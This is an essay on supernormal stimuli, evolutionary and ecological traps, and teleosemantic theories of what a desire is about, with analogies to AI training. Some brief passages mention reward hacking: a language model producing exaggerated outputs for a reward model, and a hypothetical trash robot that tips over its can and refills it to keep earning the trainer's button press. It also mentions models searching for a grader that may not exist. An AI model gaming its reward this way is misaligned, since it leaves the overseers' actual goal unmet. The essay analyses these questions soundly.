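Take $a = 0$, $b = -1$, $s = 1$ and $k = 0.5$. The response peaks where the slope of $f$ is zero, which happens when

$$x = 0.5\,(x + 1)\,e^{-(x + 0.5)}$$

The solution is about 0.29. Some values on either side of it are:

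| Stimulus $x$ | Response $f(x)$ |
|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.13 |

The tendency to respond is highest at the rewarded stimulus, so a small step in either direction hardly changes it. But a small step from there, away from the unrewarded stimulus, weakens the tendency to hold back. The total response therefore rises at first and must peak beyond the rewarded stimulus. The animal needs no memory or inherited image of an object at 0.29, because its preference for that object follows from two experiences with other objects.

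Spence's account also explains why the two stimuli have to be similar for the peak to shift. If we move the unrewarded stimulus from −1 to −3, it has almost no effect at 0, and the peak lies at about 0.02. Similarly, a rat that goes unrewarded at 500 hertz instead of 950 shows no peak shift.

For an inherited preference, natural selection takes the place of the trainer. A bird's ancestors left more offspring when they sat on eggs than when they sat on other things. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. However, it is unclear which objects would have served as $b$ for the herring gull.

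The formula works fairly well when a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, as when a light changes colour without getting brighter. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that responses in such cases peak close to the familiar stimulus, and that the peak is not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. In the worked example, it is about 6 percent higher. They also found that bell-shaped curves fit such data better than the exponential curves other researchers had often suggested.

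The formula fails when the amount of stimulation changes, as when a light gets brighter or a sound gets louder. Size can have a similar effect, since a larger object stimulates more of the eye. Both terms of the formula shrink toward zero as $x$ grows, so a sufficiently exaggerated stimulus should get almost no response. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that responses along such dimensions often keep rising instead, and that some unfamiliar stimuli get a considerably stronger response than familiar ones.

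A simpler rule can produce this. Suppose a bird's response is proportional to the amount of egg-like stimulation reaching its eye, with 0 for bare ground and 1 for a normal egg. This rule works well when the bird only has to tell eggs from bare ground. It also gives a response of 2 to an egg that produces twice the stimulation, although nothing in the bird's past favoured such an egg. The paper *Intensity generalisation* argues that similarity to a familiar stimulus, the idea behind Spence's curves, makes a poor explanation of responses to intensity. Several simple models can explain these responses if they represent what the sense organs receive.

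The rise has limits in practice. Herring gulls become wary of very large eggs. When Ross-Smith gave 54 chicks banded rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick, they pecked most at those of 3 to 4.5 millimetres.

Both explanations count against the idea that a drive responds most strongly to the thing it evolved for. A real egg satisfies the gull's drive to brood, but the object the gull most prefers may never have existed until somebody made it. From the gull's preferences alone, we could reasonably infer that its ancestors had dealt with something like eggs, but we would be wrong to infer that those eggs were large and green.

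### Why selection leaves the preference in place

Natural selection cannot act against a preference that never affects behavior, even one that seems like a serious flaw, such as a gull's willingness to abandon its own eggs for a plaster one. Suppose two gulls treat all natural eggs in the same way, but only one would prefer a giant green egg. In a colony with no giant green eggs, they behave identically and raise the same number of chicks on average, so selection favors neither. Ross-Smith describes such preferences as hidden until the animal meets the right object.

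Let $q$ be the probability that an animal meets the exaggerated object in a season, $d$ the number of offspring it loses on average by preferring that object, and $e$ the cost, also in offspring, of telling the two apart. Selection favours better discrimination only when

$$q\,d > e$$

If the object is absent, $q$ is zero and the inequality cannot hold, however disastrous the preference would be. Suppose preferring the object reduces the animal's offspring by one chick in a season when it meets the object, and better discrimination reduces them by a hundredth of a chick every season. Better discrimination is then a net benefit only if the animal meets the object in more than one season in a hundred.

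A gull with stricter standards for eggs would also sometimes reject its own, since real eggs vary. Delius notes that the last egg of a herring gull's clutch often looks different from the others, and that herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under no pressure to recognise their eggs precisely. He was still surprised that their arbitrary preferences were so definite. The account above explains why selection would tolerate a preference for green, but not why gulls prefer green in particular.

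One of the entomologists told Live Science that an occasional mating error does males little harm because sperm takes few resources to produce, and that he had never heard of a female making one. This helps explain why male beetles are so undiscriminating. The error is still harmful where ants attack the males, but beer bottles are too recent for selection to have had much time to act against it.

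### Parasites and suitors

Exaggerated objects become common when somebody benefits from making them. Food companies can make them for human tastes, and a language model in training can make them for a reward model. In nature, other animals often make them.

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Ross-Smith cites its chicks as a natural example of supernormality because their large, colourful mouths and intense begging stimulate host parents more than the hosts' own chicks do, though she notes contrary evidence from one study. A single cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest can sound like a whole brood, and the parents respond to its call much as they would to a brood of their own. The cuckoo may therefore only need to match the natural signal of several chicks rather than exceed it. Models of the contest between parasite and host suggest that a parasite also has to keep its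 exaggeration below some threshold, since hosts could otherwise use it to recognise the intruder.

Courting males can exploit preferences that females already have. Ross-Smith cites experiments in which female widowbirds preferred males whose tails the researchers had lengthened, and female least auklets, a kind of seabird, preferred males with artificial crests, although males of their species have no crests. Females can also prefer exaggerated traits that occur naturally. *Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)* describes earlier work by Moodie on two neighbouring stickleback populations, in which males averaged 51 millimetres long in one and 80 in the other. Females from the population with small males preferred the large males to their own.

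If females already have a preference of this kind, a male that happens to develop a longer tail or a crest will leave more offspring, and the trait can spread. According to Ross-Smith, researchers have shown with simple neural network models that such a bias can lead to exaggerated signals even when the exaggeration serves no other purpose.

In a *sensory trap*, a male imitates something that females respond to for reasons unrelated to mating. Male water mites of the species *Neumania papillator* tremble their legs near a hunting female, who mistakes the vibrations for prey and approaches. Her drive to catch prey was useful long before any male exploited it, and she would go hungry without it.

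A trap doesn't always harm the animal that falls into it. Male fiddler crabs build small hoods of sand or pillars of mud beside their burrows, and females run to these as they would to any object that offers shelter from predators. The females find mates more quickly and are at less risk on the way.

Once an imitation is common, selection can also separate the response to it from the response to the original. Female sea lampreys find spawning grounds by following a chemical that larvae release, and males release the same chemical to attract them. Females use a second compound in the male's scent to tell males from larvae. In some species of goodeid, a family of small freshwater fish, males have a yellow band on the tail that resembles a damselfly larva, which the females eat. Where the band is most conspicuous, females are less inclined to treat it as food but find it just as attractive in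 a mate.

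## Animals whose cues no longer lead to what they need

In early summer, some mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt. The cue they follow still exists, but it now appears in places where eggs cannot survive. This is an evolutionary mismatch, as is people's taste for sweetness in a world of cheap sugar. Other animals keep their defences against predators that have disappeared, and some captive birds make hunting movements when there seems to be nothing to hunt.

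### Mayflies on the road

Mayflies grow up in water and have to lay their eggs there. The adults live briefly and mate in swarms at dusk, after which each female lays 6,000 to 9,000 eggs. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads*, studied six species beside a mountain creek near Budapest, where an asphalt road runs a few metres from the water. After mating, many females flew to and fro above the road, touched it repeatedly and laid their eggs on it, as they do at the creek, but eggs laid on asphalt always die.

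Mayflies lay eggs on asphalt roads, often when the asphalt is completely dry. Entomologists had suggested that wet asphalt shines like water, which doesn't explain the eggs laid on dry roads. They had also suggested that mayflies use roads as landmarks for swarming, but mayflies don't lay eggs on landmarks.

The researchers suspected polarisation. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. Direct sunlight vibrates in all of these directions equally, but light reflected from a smooth, level surface vibrates mostly from side to side, which makes it horizontally polarised. People barely notice the difference, but many water insects use horizontal polarisation to find water.

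To test this, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. These are the totals for one species, from 24 counts on the evening of 11 May 1997:

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | 29 |
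| Shiny aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | 2 |

The black plastic and the black cloth were equally warm and almost equally dark, so neither temperature nor brightness can explain the difference. Some insects probably landed more than once, but this could hardly account for such a large gap. The mayfly swarm followed the plastic when the researchers held it level and slowly carried it away, but ignored it when they held it upright.

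Light from the dry road was 31% polarised. The creek's polarisation was patchier, because ripples scatter the reflection and light coming up from below the surface is polarised vertically. Kriska and colleagues therefore suggested that asphalt can be a supernormal stimulus. This is plausible, but they did not compare the number of eggs laid on the road and the creek.

*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports a later experiment above the Danube that tested polarisation without using different materials. Researchers photographed about 150,000 mayflies around two kinds of light source, and horizontally polarised light attracted 5 to 10 times as many as unpolarised light. Roads can also attract mayflies that have already found a creek. *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017)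 describes females of one species that swarm over a creek and then fly upstream, but may turn at a bridge and follow the road instead.

### When a poor habitat becomes a trap

Biologists call a poor habitat an *ecological trap* when animals choose it because of cues that used to indicate a good one. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) treat this as one kind of *evolutionary trap*, a category that covers any decision, such as what to eat or whom to mate with, in which a cue no longer leads to its usual result.

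Let $P$ be how strongly animals prefer a habitat when they are free to choose, and $W$ the average number of surviving offspring they leave there. A habitat is a trap if

$$P_{\text{bad}} \ge P_{\text{good}} \quad\text{and}\quad W_{\text{bad}} < W_{\text{good}}$$

Animals that settle in a poor habitat only because the good one is full still prefer the good one. In the worst cases of mistaken preference, as Robertson and Blumstein (2019) point out, animals prefer the option that leaves them with the fewest offspring.

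The second condition clearly holds for mayflies on asphalt, since $W_{\text{bad}}$ is zero. The evidence for the first condition is good but less direct, because it comes mostly from the insects' behaviour and from tests with plastic sheets.

Solar panels also reflect horizontally polarised light. In ScienceBlog's *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects*, the ecologist Bruce Robertson calls them ecological traps for many types of insect. However, Enviweb notes that the 2010 study behind this claim measured how attractive the panels were, not what happened to the insects' reproduction. Researchers have tested two ways to change the cue. In the 2010 study, white grid lines made panels 10 to 26 times less attractive but reduced their output by about 1.8%. Other researchers copied the texture of rose petals onto panel covers and tested them beside the creek near Budapest. *Bioreplicated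 coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that this removes almost all of the harmful reflection.

A trap can shrink a population even if most animals avoid it. Suppose each female that lays in the creek leaves 1.2 surviving daughters on average, and a fraction $m$ of females lay on the road, where no eggs survive. The population then changes by a factor of $1.2(1-m)$ each generation, so it shrinks if more than one in six females lay on the road. In practice, survivors may do better when there are fewer of them, which would reduce the effect.

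Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trapped population can die out if it falls too low before it adapts. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* presents a mathematical model in which extinction is more likely when a good habitat deteriorates than when people add a bad one beside it, such as a road next to a healthy creek.

### Squirrels without snakes

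California ground squirrels have lived alongside rattlesnakes and gopher snakes for many thousands of generations. *Development of Antisnake Defenses in California Ground Squirrels (Spermophilus Beecheyi)* (Smith, Coss and colleagues, 1993) describes two defences, resistance to rattlesnake venom and behaviour towards snakes. A squirrel that finds a snake approaches to inspect it, waves its tail from side to side and throws dirt at it. This discourages the snake from striking and often makes it leave.

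Neither rattlesnakes nor gopher snakes live around Lake Tahoe or Mount Shasta, and the squirrels there may descend from animals that had faced little danger from these snakes for an estimated 300,000 years. Researchers compared adults from both places with adults from Folsom Lake, where the snakes are common. In five-minute laboratory trials, they exposed each squirrel to a caged rattlesnake or gopher snake. The Tahoe and Shasta squirrels behaved much like those from Folsom Lake.

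A second experiment tested whether squirrels have to learn what a snake is. Pups born in the laboratory to the Folsom Lake population met a caged gopher snake and, for comparison, a guinea pig. They recognised the snake at 40 or 41 days old, the first day they showed any sign of seeing patterns. The pups then used the adults' tactics, which are dangerous for an animal small enough for the snake to eat. The drive therefore appears before it is useful, possibly because the brain circuits for it develop most reliably at that age.

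One critic argued that a snake in a laboratory cage may alarm any squirrel, so the experiment may not have revealed an old defence against snakes in particular. The researchers replied that the squirrels' behaviour is specialised for dealing with snakes, and that other populations without snakes had kept it too. The reply is convincing about the behaviour, since throwing dirt is not a general sign of fear. Occasional breeding with squirrels from snake country may also have kept the defence going, in which case 300,000 years would overstate how long it has lasted unaided.

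These defences don't last forever. Researchers tested Arctic ground squirrels, which have also lived without snakes for a very long time, and found no evidence of the specialised behaviour that the California squirrels showed.

Squirrels can also search for a predator that isn't there, much as some language models look for a grader that may not exist. In *Isolation rearing reveals latent antisnake behavior in California ground squirrels*, researchers played alarm calls to six wild-caught and six laboratory-reared squirrels as they came out of a nest box. All twelve had lived alone for about three years, yet the researchers found signs of antisnake behaviour even in the laboratory-reared squirrels, which had no experience of the wild. The evidence is suggestive at best because each group had only six animals.

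### What pronghorn run from

The pronghorn, a hoofed mammal of the North American plains, can run at 55 miles per hour for half a mile and at 45 for longer, according to Nautilus. No predator living there today is nearly as fast. In *American Pronghorn*, the zoologist John Byers proposed that pronghorn evolved their speed, and their habit of gathering in groups, in response to predators that died out about ten thousand years ago. These included fast-running hyenas, lions and *Miracinonyx*, a slender cat often called the American cheetah.

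Running fast requires a lot from an animal's muscles and bones, and an animal gains little from being much faster than anything that chases it. If pronghorn are far faster than they need to be now, they may once have needed that speed.

National Geographic's *Did false cheetahs give pronghorn a need for speed* objects that Byers inferred the American cheetah's speed largely from its appearance. Its long legs and large nasal openings resemble a sprinter's, but nobody has seen it hunt. In 2026, researchers sequenced DNA from four fossils of the cat, which turned out to be a close relative of the puma. The abstract of their paper, *Paleogenomics reveals arctic range and local dietary specialization in the American "cheetah"*, describes the comparison with African cheetahs as based on limited data and untested assumptions.

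UC Santa Cruz's *Not a cheetah* (2026) presents the American cheetah's ancestry as a challenge to the usual account of pronghorn speed. But a relative of the puma can still evolve to run fast, so ancestry is weak evidence against that account. The cat's diet and anatomy are more informative. Vernimmen (2026), in *DNA Reveals the Extinct ‘American Cheetah’ Wasn’t Actually a Cheetah*, reports that the Yukon cats probably ate a lot of fish, while chemical traces in the Wyoming bones resemble those of predators that ate pronghorn, horses, bison and bighorn sheep. The cat probably ran fast, though not as fast as a modern cheetah, and it had flexible forelimbs for grappling with prey. It may therefore have chased pronghorn, but it did not specialize in them.

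Pronghorn may instead have evolved long legs mainly for travel and gained speed as a result. Hoofed mammals in open country tend to have legs suited to travelling efficiently over long distances. *Ecometric Investigation of Artiodactyl Locomotion in Miocene Assemblages from the Great Plains* uses the proportions of ankle bones to study this link in extinct animals, but warns that shared ancestry can make the bones hard to interpret. National Geographic's *Of Pronghorn and Predators* points out that much slower animals still kill fawns and females, so living predators still exert selection on pronghorn.

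Byers's general proposal remains reasonable, especially since he named several predators and not just one cat. But it is a much weaker inference than the one about squirrels. Researchers can compare how squirrels from Lake Tahoe and Folsom Lake respond to a live rattlesnake. They can't run a similar test on pronghorn, because they have no population that evolved without fast predators and *Miracinonyx* is extinct.

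### Catching flies that are not there

In 1937 Konrad Lorenz described a hand-raised starling that seemed to hunt without any prey. It moved its head as if watching an insect, flew up, snapped at the air and returned to its perch. There it beat its bill from side to side, as birds do to kill an insect, and swallowed. It then relaxed its feathers, as it did after a real meal. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, Lorenz climbed a ladder to look for flies near the ceiling and found none.

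Lorenz called such behaviour *vacuum activity*. He explained it with a model in which each instinct builds up its own energy, like water filling a tank. The right stimulus normally opens a valve, and performing the behaviour drains the tank. If the stimulus is absent for long enough, the pressure alone forces the valve open.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked Lorenz's theory of instinct in 1953, and critics accused Lorenz of choosing examples to fit principles he already held. Other researchers found that many sequences of behaviour end when the animal receives a particular kind of stimulation, not when it has used up energy in some final act. A gull sitting on a full clutch of eggs hardly moves, so it is difficult to see how sitting there would use up that energy. Escape also fits the theory poorly, because an animal that has met no predators for a month does not obviously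 need to flee.

The observations don't depend on Lorenz's tank model. The MIT lecture treats vacuum activity as an extreme case of a falling threshold, in which an animal responds to weaker stimuli the longer it goes without the usual one. The starling may have been snapping at specks of dust too small for Lorenz to notice, even from his ladder.

Dust bathing in hens supports this explanation. On wire floors with no litter, hens go through all the movements of a dust bath, squatting, shaking their wings and raking with their bills. They often do this beside the feed trough, where they can rake the food, so they may be treating the feed as dust even though the behaviour appears to have no object. By contrast, *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher* reports "vacuum alarms" from both wild and hand-raised birds as evidence that the behaviour can start spontaneously.

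Showing that an animal lacked the natural stimulus is much easier than proving it had no stimulus at all, which is almost impossible. If Lorenz described the starling correctly, it needed no fly to start hunting, and performing the hunting movements seemed to satisfy it for a while. In that case, the movements themselves were part of what satisfied it, although they provided no food.

### How long such drives last

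Selection removes a harmful drive at a speed that depends mainly on its cost. Suppose one animal in a thousand lacks the drive and passes this on to all its offspring, while animals with the drive leave a fraction $s$ fewer offspring. The ratio of animals without the drive to animals with it then grows by a factor of $1/(1-s)$ in each generation. The number of generations until the two types are equally common is

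$$t = \frac{\ln 999}{-\ln(1-s)}$$

| Offspring lost because of the drive | Generations until half the population lacks it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 10% | 66 |
| 1% | 687 |
| 0.01% | about 69,000 |

This simple model ignores chance, which matters a great deal when the drive reduces fitness only slightly. It also assumes that some animals already lack the drive. If none do, selection cannot remove it until a suitable mutation appears, however harmful the drive is.

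A female mayfly near a road that ignored polarised light would avoid the asphalt but might also miss the creek. She would do better to check the surface after landing and leave if it was dry. Some water insects do this, but Kriska and colleagues saw no sign of it in the six mayfly species they watched. Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005) note in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* that animals can also adapt by learning, but this is little help to mayflies because they die long before they could find out what happened to their eggs.

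Like the gulls' preference for giant green eggs, the squirrels' defence probably persists because it hardly ever affects what the squirrels do where there are no snakes. The similarity between the populations also suggested to the researchers that the behaviour has low heritability, meaning that little of the variation between individuals comes from genetic differences. Selection would then have had little genetic variation to act on, even if the defence modestly reduced the squirrels' fitness.

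A drive that neither helps nor harms an animal can still disappear, because natural selection doesn't remove the mutations that damage it. This usually takes a very long time, and longer still if the same genes also do something useful. For example, the DNA study of *Miracinonyx* found a broken copy of a gene for tasting sourness in every cat examined, from pumas to lions. Vernimmen reports that the gene probably stopped working in the cats' common ancestor millions of years ago.

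## The frog and the fly: what a selected state is about

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is usually an insect, but the frog will snap at a pellet too. Some state in its brain connects the sight to the snap. As with the squirrel's glass nut, the frog is mistaken about the pellet if that state is about food or flies, but not if it is about small, dark, moving things.

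Similarly, when an AI system does something its designers didn't want, either it has misjudged how to reach their goal or it has competently pursued a different one. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories on which a state's *content*, or what it is about, depends on what natural selection or a similar process selected it for.

### Why causes are not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a simpler theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it, makes error impossible. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so the state would be about flies-or-pellets and the frog could never be wrong.

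A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still their function. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this to vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. Looking up at a cloud is wasted effort, so selection must have kept the response because of the occasions when there was an eagle. The call therefore means *eagle*, even if most calls are false alarms.

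Suppose a signal $R$ leads whatever uses it to do $B$, and the user's biological purpose is to achieve $E$. On Papineau's account, $R$ then represents the condition $C$ that ensures $B$ brings about $E$. The user can be another animal or another part of the same animal, such as the system that controls a frog's tongue.

### Four verdicts on the frog

Teleosemantic theories differ over the frog:

| Philosopher | What determines the content | Content of the frog's state | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
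|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Millikan | What the user of the signal needs | Frog food | Yes |
| Karen Neander | What selection shaped the detector to respond to | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Fred Dretske (1986) | What the signal has the function of indicating | Nothing definite | No definite answer |
| David Papineau | What the larger system needs | Fly, stomach-filler or nutrient source | Depends on the system |

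Millikan starts from the frog's prey-catching system, which helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. The signal that triggers the snap doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough for those ancestors to benefit.

One objection is that the frog's ancestors needed more than food. An infected fly could kill a frog, and so could a crow standing nearby, so perhaps the state means *uninfected food with no crow around*. Paul Pietroski made a related objection using imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu an enjoyable brain state that occurs when they see red. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection keeps the mutation only because it helps kimu escape. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means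 something like *fewer snorf this way*, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would approach a group of them gathered around a red flag.

Millikan accepts this result. She argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, since a tortoise can think of something as food without being able to see that the thing is nutritious. This is a fair point about tortoises, but it is odd to call the kimu mistaken about snorf when they run to the flag. It seems more natural to say they wanted to see red and got what they wanted.

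Millikan takes the frog's state to be about the benefit, food, whereas Neander takes it to be about the cue, a small, dark, moving thing. Neander argues that selection can only have favoured sensitivities that frogs had. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrients, so selection cannot have shaped it to respond to them. Selection favoured the response because small, dark, moving things were often nutritious, but on her view that fact is not part of the state's content. Her view still allows the frog to make errors. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a brain region, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

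In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish version of a 1998 paper, Papineau objects that a function is always an effect, and that detecting something is not an effect. Neander replies that responding to something means being caused by it to do something else, and selection can favour that disposition like any other. Papineau also asks why we should say that the frog snaps in response to small black things when we could equally say that it snaps in response to flies. Neander has a good answer to this, which is that the frog responds to flies only because of how they look, so the two descriptions do not explain the snap equally well.

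Dretske's own example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. These pull it down toward mud with little oxygen, where it can live. A bar magnet held above the bacteria can lead them upward to their deaths. We can then say either that the magnets gave the wrong direction for low oxygen or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field, and the history of selection fits both descriptions. The frog's state raises the same difficulty. Dretske suggested that a state has definite content only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting the same thing, because the state could not then indicate just a fixed list of cues. Barry Loewer replied that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is finite after all. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

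### The indeterminacy problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that teleosemantics could never settle whether the frog's state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. If the two nearly always coincided in the frog's past, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, so selection cannot distinguish between them.

The usual reply is that a trait is selected *for* an effect only if that effect caused the trait's success. Every heart that pumped blood also made a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so hearts are for pumping. This answers Fodor's general point but doesn't help with the frog, because its success depended both on the fly being food and on the fly being small, dark and moving, which is how the frog detected it.

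Neander illustrates the difficulty with an antelope. A gene alters the antelope's haemoglobin, so it takes up more oxygen, can live on higher ground, finds richer pasture and has more offspring. Selection kept the gene because of the whole sequence. The frog's snap likewise leads to a catch, a full stomach, nutrients in the blood and eventually offspring. If we ask what the snap needed to be useful, it seems arbitrary to stop at food. The state that triggers the snap could equally mean *something that will help me reproduce*.

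In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga separates two versions of the problem. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire when a small target moves across part of its visual field, and which catches its prey about 95% of the time. The first version concerns different stages of the same causal path, such as the mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on the dragonfly's eye. The second concerns different properties of the mosquito, which is black, small, nutritious and not poisonous. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory can rule out the light as what the neurons represent, since light does not feed a dragonfly, but cannot determine which of the mosquito's properties they represent.

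We could say the state represents all of these properties together. Artiga rejects this because a theory has to assign plausible contents as well as definite ones. He borrows Neander's example of a theory on which every mental state means *today is Tuesday*, which is definite but obviously wrong.

Papineau's *Is Representation Rife?* offers a more promising solution, which begins with Neander's work on malfunction. The lungs help deliver oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles get none, the heart may be what is malfunctioning. If the lungs fail to put oxygen into the blood, the lungs are malfunctioning. Oxygenating the blood is therefore the function *peculiar* to the lungs, although they contribute to many later effects.

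Papineau applies this to desires. A desire for food contributes to digestion, health and offspring, but so do the stomach and other organs. The desire's specific function is to obtain food. Once we know what an animal wants, we can work out what its beliefs are about, because a belief's function is to guide behaviour towards satisfying whatever desires are active. If an animal specifically wants a fly, as a person may want chocolate and not just any food, the belief that makes it flick its tongue is true only if a fly is within reach.

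Frogs are probably too simple for this. They seem to have separate visual channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, and brain damage can disrupt one ability without affecting the others. Papineau first concluded that the frog's state has no definite content. He later thought it might have different contents for different systems: *fly* for the system that catches prey, *stomach-filler* for the system that also swallows it, and *nutrient source* for the system that digests it.

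This solution depends on treating beliefs and desires as the relevant system. Papineau concedes that a person's beliefs about possible sexual partners would be about possible co-parents if we treated them as part of a larger system for conceiving children. We have good reason not to, since we explain people's actions by what they want. But this choice of system depends on what we are trying to explain, and the history of selection doesn't determine it.

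### What a desire is for

Most of this literature concerns belief-like states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Papineau starts with desires instead, because a belief has no characteristic effect. A belief that there is ice cream in the fridge may lead a person to open the fridge or to stay out of the kitchen, depending on what the person wants.

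*The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of Papineau's 1993 book *Philosophical Naturalism*, explains why this order matters. Papineau uses selection to define what a desire is for, namely the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. Without this independent definition, we could not determine what either beliefs or desires are about if we defined a true belief as one that leads to the satisfaction of desires, and a satisfied desire as one whose aim comes about when the beliefs behind the action are true.

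On Papineau's account, if selection gave us an innate desire, the desire's object is something that our ancestors' versions of it sometimes brought about. The premise in C. S. Lewis's argument that natural desires have real objects would then be nearly true by definition. But it would not show that heaven exists, because the object of Joy would be whatever earthly result caused selection to keep it.

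The account has trouble with desires that could not have such a history. People want to be immortal, and they want rain tomorrow although wanting it doesn't bring rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the desire to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing two carrots as horns, which probably nobody has ever had. Papineau can reply that we build new desires out of concepts that got their content from older ones. He would then need to explain why some desires get their content this way and others get it directly from selection.

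J. T. Whyte proposed a different way to fill the gap. As the philosopher Jake Chandler summarizes it, Whyte started from the idea that fulfilling a desire usually makes it go away and makes the person more likely to repeat the action that fulfilled it when the desire returns. He used these two effects to identify the content of basic desires, and built up the content of other desires from there.

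Papineau objects to the idea that fulfilment ends desire. Eating salted peanuts can increase the desire for them, and people sometimes stop wanting grapes because they cannot reach them. These are real difficulties, but his objection to reinforcement is weaker. He points out that he often satisfies his desire for chocolate at the corner shop without coming to want to visit the shop for its own sake. But Whyte's account only requires that he be more likely to go there the next time he wants chocolate.

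Papineau also uses the example of a desire to eat something sweet. Suppose a person with this desire drinks an artificially sweetened soda, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. The craving stops, and the person reaches for the same soda next time. On Whyte's account, the soda seems to have satisfied the desire. On the simplest version of Papineau's account, it has not, since selection presumably kept the desire because sweet food provides energy.

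However, the disagreement may disappear if we use Papineau's later idea of a peculiar function. He argues that sex without conception satisfies the desire for sex, since conception also depends on the reproductive organs. By the same reasoning, getting energy from sweet food also depends on the digestive system, so the desire's own function may be only to obtain something sweet. The soda then satisfies the desire on both accounts. It is hard to be sure, because Neander's test works by finding the part that is at fault, and when somebody drinks the soda, the drink is new but no part of the body is at fault.

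The two accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the soda tasted sweet but left the craving as strong as before, it would satisfy the desire on Papineau's later account but not on Whyte's. Whyte also required that whatever satisfies a desire keep its effects however much the person's senses improved. So if a drinker would reject the soda after learning to taste the difference, it might not have been what the drinker wanted.

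### Selection and reinforcement in a trained network

Neither account requires genes. Papineau allows selection to happen during learning, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar because it gets food. Reinforcement learning on a language model is fairly similar, since it favours some of the answers the model generates. In pretraining, the model doesn't generate answers for training to select from. But the philosopher Justin Garson has argued that keeping some things and not others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces. On a stricter view of selection, perhaps only tendencies from reinforcement learning would have functions.

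In Alex Turner's essay, a trainer rewards a trash-collecting robot by pressing a button. On Papineau's account, the robot's tendency to collect trash has a sequence of past effects: the trash enters the can, the trainer presses the button, and the network changes. The last two effects also depend on the trainer and the training program, so the tendency's peculiar function is to put trash in the can.

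On Whyte's account, a satisfier has to end the drive for the time being and strengthen the behaviour. Getting a piece of trash into the can ends the robot's pursuit of it, but strengthens nothing if the trainer isn't there to press the button. A press for no reason strengthens whatever the robot was doing but leaves the trash on the floor, so the robot will still go after it. Only trash in the can followed by a press does both. The trainer's response is therefore part of what the robot wants, which it wasn't on Papineau's account.

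The owner presumably wanted a clean room. Under both accounts, a robot that tipped the can over and filled it again would satisfy its drive, provided the trainer kept pressing the button. The owner's intention affected the robot's objective only by influencing which behaviour the trainer rewarded. A more careful trainer might not have pressed the button after seeing the robot tip the can over, and the robot might then have acquired a different objective.

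The accounts differ more sharply once training is over. Developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it, so nothing the model achieves afterwards can strengthen its behaviour the way training did. Read literally, Whyte's account implies that the released model has no basic desires, although it behaves just as it did at the end of training. A defender could reply that the model's desires depend on what *would* strengthen its behaviour if training resumed. Papineau's account avoids the problem because it relies on the model's training history, which stays the same after training stops.

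### Whether language models have desires

Papineau sets a low bar for beliefs and desires. A creature needs some states that aim at particular results and others that carry information it can use to pursue them. These states don't have to be conscious or have parts that combine like the words of a sentence.

Language models plausibly have the informational half. A model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that its later layers use. Training gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog". On Millikan's theory, the embedding is the signal and the later layers are its user. During pretraining, those layers succeed when they predict the next token, so the embedding for "Paris" may be about how text containing that word tends to continue. But how the text continues depends partly on facts about the city, so the embedding may be about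 Paris itself, which raises the frog problem again. The case that it is about the city is stronger if later training rewards the model for getting facts right.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), considered several theories of content, including teleosemantics. They concluded that large language models do have internal representations, but they left open whether the models have dispositions to act that are robust enough for them to have beliefs and desires.

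Sceptics about desires in language models have a strong case. A user's request gives the model an aim for one conversation, and the next user may give it the opposite aim. The model can also write "I want to be free" in the voice of a fictional character, because it learned to predict what people of all kinds would write. Its statements about what it wants are therefore weak evidence that it wants anything. A drive has to last across many requests, and showing that it does requires behavioural experiments like those on game-playing agents.

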